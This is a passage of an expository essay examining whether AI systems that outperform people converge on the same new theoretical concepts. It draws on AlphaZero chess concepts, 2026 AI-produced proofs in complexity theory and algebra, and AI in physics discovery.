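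The main problem with all this evidence is that the models did not develop separately. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and vision models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking. Many models of matter learn from the same few databases of calculations. Most of the models are also transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that run well on existing chips, which could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Agreement among fifty such models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent ones.

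In the results on matter, shared data explained much of the similarity between models on familiar inputs, and shared design explained much of it on unfamiliar ones. Comparing vision models with language models avoids some of this overlap, because the vision models have seen no text and the language models have seen no pictures. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model may be learning what interests people.

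Proteins look more promising, because evolution produced their sequences and nobody had to sort them into categories. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models given a protein's sequence and models given its three-dimensional structure were nearly twice as similar to each other as the most similar comparable pairs for small molecules. But several of these models had learned from both sequences and structures, and some of the others had learned to predict sequences from structures.

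## New concepts from AI systems that outperform people

The models in these comparisons mostly learned to represent things that people had already photographed, described or calculated. The UChicago XLab essayist, by contrast, forecasts systems that go beyond human ability and invent theoretical concepts foreign to us. Some AI systems now outperform people at chess and at proving theorems, so we can examine whether people understand the ideas these systems use and whether separate systems found the same ones.

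### Chess without human teachers

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside it for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation, which we can write as a list of weights, *v*. Suppose *z*⁺ is the network's internal list of numbers for a line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and *z*⁻ is the list for one that it rejects. The researchers looked for weights that make *v* · *z*⁺ larger than *v* · *z*⁻ across many such pairs, with as few non-zero weights as possible. For example, take these two pairs:

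*z*⁺ = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and *z*⁻ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4)

*z*⁺ = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and *z*⁻ = (0.3, 0.5, 0.5)

The weights (1, 0, 0) work for both pairs, because 0.9 is more than 0.1 and 0.8 is more than 0.3. The second number alone would fail on the first pair, and the third would fail on both.

A direction found in this way might represent a concept every strong player already knows, so the researchers kept only the directions that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. They also tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions. If the training did not help that version choose moves in new positions, they dropped the concept.

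Each grandmaster first solved some positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally solved new positions. All four improved, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

People can therefore learn something from ideas that arose without human examples. But four players are a small sample, and practice on one type of position might help even a player who never grasps the idea behind it. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but they had already removed every concept that the weaker program could not learn from examples. The grandmasters never saw those concepts, so the experiment could not have revealed an idea that people are unable to learn. AlphaZero also examines tens of thousands of positions a second, which no grandmaster can learn to do.

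The experiment doesn't show whether another program would find the same concepts. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, often pushes a rook's pawn far up the board, but volunteers built it on the same design, so the two programs are not very independent. Chess is also a human invention, which makes these ideas more like the essayist's specialised concepts than like force or electron.

### Two refutations of one hypothesis

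In 2026 AI systems from two companies solved the same mathematical problems, so we can compare their methods. The first problem concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three of them. The goal is to set the switches so that every rule is obeyed. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs exponential time, growing at least as fast as 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero.

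In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and Anthropic gives the same date for its own. Both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both:

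2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

As *n* grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, although it shrinks extremely slowly.

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in the main text with a small example. It has three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so we can't count settings for each rule separately and multiply. Now add a dial, *T*, and let the second rule read

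(1 − *T*) × (switch 2) + *T* × (switch 3)

in place of switch 2. If we score each setting by how well it obeys the rules and add up the scores, the total is 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two easy parts with 3 and 1 good settings, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope of the line is −2, so going back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the number we wanted.

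The full algorithm does this with a more complicated curve and many dial positions. Splitting 100 switches into two independent groups of 50 reduces the number of settings to try from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 2⁵⁰.

OpenAI's second algorithm, in an appendix, is the one that matches Anthropic's speed. It uses a tensor network, a set of tables of numbers in which neighbouring tables share variables. Anthropic's algorithm also uses tensor networks (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). It rewrites the links between tables as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when calculated in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process.

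Each round squares the number of tables, *K*, which doubles log *K*, and divides the exponent by roughly √2. After ℓ rounds, log *K* has grown by a factor of 2^ℓ and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of about √(2^ℓ). The exponent is therefore roughly proportional to 1/√log *K*, which produces the square root in the running time.

The two systems both arrived at tensor networks and the same speed, but they calculate with the networks differently. OpenAI's algorithm again reconstructs a quantity from values and rates of change, while Anthropic's adds signed terms. The difference is substantive, because Majdoddin proves a limit on a class of methods that includes Anthropic's algorithm but not OpenAI's. Some of the agreement comes from earlier human work. Majdoddin traces the log log *n* in Anthropic's running time to sparsification, an older technique for splitting a formula into many formulas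 with fewer rules, which OpenAI's proof also uses.

Within weeks, people were building on the new algorithms. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the savings from 3-SAT to every problem that an imaginary computer able to guess could solve in a given time.

Majdoddin named Anthropic's method Signed Network Sums and showed that it includes two older methods as special cases. For four tables, each linked to all the others by a variable with *N* values, the method takes about *N*^3.93 steps, while the older methods need at least *N*⁴. Majdoddin also reduced the puzzle size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For puzzles with one rule per switch, that size fell from about 2^33858 rules to 2^420, still more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

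Signed Network Sums is a good candidate for a new theoretical concept because it applies beyond the original problem and does something that older methods cannot. It doesn't seem foreign to people, but Anthropic's Claude models searched for and developed the proofs in Majdoddin's paper and drafted the text, so the paper is weak evidence of what people could understand by themselves.

Most of the surrounding theory also survived the refutation, as much of Newton's mechanics survived Einstein's relativity. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form if a more modest hypothesis from 1990 is true. For 3-SAT puzzles that can be drawn on a page without crossing lines, the old hypothesis ruled out running times of 2^*o*(√*n*), and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out 2^*O*(*n*^(½ − *ε*)) for every *ε* above zero.

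### Two proofs on one day

The second shared problem is about two ways to combine the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

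On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, called them "dual proofs". According to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that an *n* × *n* table requires exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) steps, and OpenAI's shows that it requires exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))). If log *n* is 4,096 and the constants hidden by the Ω are ignored, Anthropic's bound is *n*¹⁶ and OpenAI's is *n*⁸. Both exponents keep growing with *n*, so no fixed power of *n* is enough, as Valiant conjectured.

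The different bounds show that the two arguments are not identical. A Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), describes the proofs as similar in some ideas but different at some key steps. It also quotes Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. If he is right, two systems went beyond existing human methods and came up with partly the same ideas, which is the best evidence so far that separate systems converge on new theoretical concepts.

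Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that many of that month's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and takes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools. But mathematicians have studied tensors since the nineteenth century, and Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed a geometric approach to Valiant's problem in 2001. Both models were presumably trained on text about it, so their agreement may show that human mathematicians had already found a promising direction. Three days after the release, when the Chinese report appeared, no mathematician had checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand, so it was too early to say how well people would understand it.

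### "Alien craziness" after three weeks

We can follow one expert's reaction to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture over several weeks. The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, in which the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It holds that finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is extremely hard, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had been working on the conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026.

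Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her first messages about the proof in a blog post in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" and called this "alien craziness". She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI model.

Just over three weeks later she announced a talk on the proof, in which she described the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard way of writing a message so that errors show up. For every group of the message's bits, it records 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The message 10 has four groups (neither bit, the first, the second and both), so its code is 0101. The message 11 becomes 0110. The codes for any two different messages differ in exactly half their places.

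So a construction that seemed alien to an expert was recognized within a month as a variation on a familiar one. Some of its strangeness came from the writing rather than the idea. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for faster ways to solve two other well-known problems, but the company let two human researchers, Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, write the paper, so readers saw the idea in a form meant for people. Moshkovitz also had unusual help. She studied the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. She suspected at first that a more natural code might also give a proof, so another system might have solved the problem without this construction.

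Moshkovitz called her account a "mental map" of the proof, but we can't learn from it how the model represented the idea. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, raises this problem in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). He says that people who solve a problem share the thinking that led them to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. Readers of an AI proof can check every step and still have a different concept from the one that guided the search, if any single concept did.

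### A counterexample built from multiplication

A surprising result can also consist of old ideas. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn each point into another point using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two different points that are very close together to the same place, then it never sends any two different points to the same place. In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions, a map that sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

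In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for the formula to work. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

Tao then rebuilds the counterexample from the multiplication of simple polynomials. The cubic (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)(*z* − 3), for example, can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, because *z* − 1, *z* − 2 or *z* − 3 can be the linear factor. But if we change the factors slightly, their roots also move only slightly, and we can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor. So once we have fixed how the factors are scaled, no two nearby pairs give the same product.

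This map has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. For one type of slice, the possible pairs correspond exactly to the points of ordinary three-dimensional space, and the counterexample follows. He can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

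The result in Tao's version is new, and so is the use of multiplication for this purpose, but a nineteenth-century algebraist would know all the concepts. Other AI proofs also seem to start from human work. Scientific American describes one that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016 begins where his own paper stopped, then uses additional techniques to overcome the limits of his strategy.

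People also chose the problems in all these cases and stated them in human terms. A system that proves a human conjecture has to end with a statement in human concepts, whatever concepts it uses along the way. A system that posed its own questions might produce concepts less familiar to us.

### Physics without a new framework

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think AI systems for physics mainly lack the ability to ask the right question. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. AI has produced examples of the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter. Their table has only a question mark for AI under new frameworks.

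Their paper appeared in July. In October OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions. Physicists had been using those theories for decades, so the proof made an existing framework more rigorous but did not supply a new one.

Shalyt and colleagues also see a trend against the essayist's forecast. Early AI programs for physics searched for equations, whereas many of the most successful recent ones, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict accurately without any explicit law. The researchers compare these models to Maya astronomy. On this evidence, better prediction has not led to new theories. But Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to what developers reward, so it doesn't show what AI systems are capable of.

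An AI system that outperforms people may also contain concepts that nobody has extracted. Shalyt and colleagues mention that AI systems might develop mathematics that they can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. They suggest that we might recognise such a discovery by how much it compresses a system's predictions.

### Models that have not read the answer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trained on largely the same mathematical papers, so their agreement is a little like that of Newton and Leibniz, who both developed calculus after reading much the same mathematics. AlphaZero learned without such shared texts, but it has not produced a theory of the physical world.

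One way to limit what a model has read is to train it only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the text at 1911 and seeing whether a model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. One such model is Ranke-4B, which economists at the University of Zurich trained on text from before 1913, though they wanted to study how people at the time saw the world. No model of this kind seems to have produced general relativity.

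A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from. A success could come from a modern editor's preface accidentally left in the training text, or from a question that gave away the answer, such as whether gravity could be a curvature of spacetime.

Even if the model clearly succeeded, the result would concern only one tradition, because the model could have read Bernhard Riemann on curved spaces and Einstein's own early papers on gravity. It would be building on the same work as Einstein. To find out whether a separate tradition would reach the same theory, researchers would need a model that learned from measurements without human books. The networks that learned from orbits came closer, but they calculated something like Newton's force most accurately when researchers had deliberately shortened their memory.
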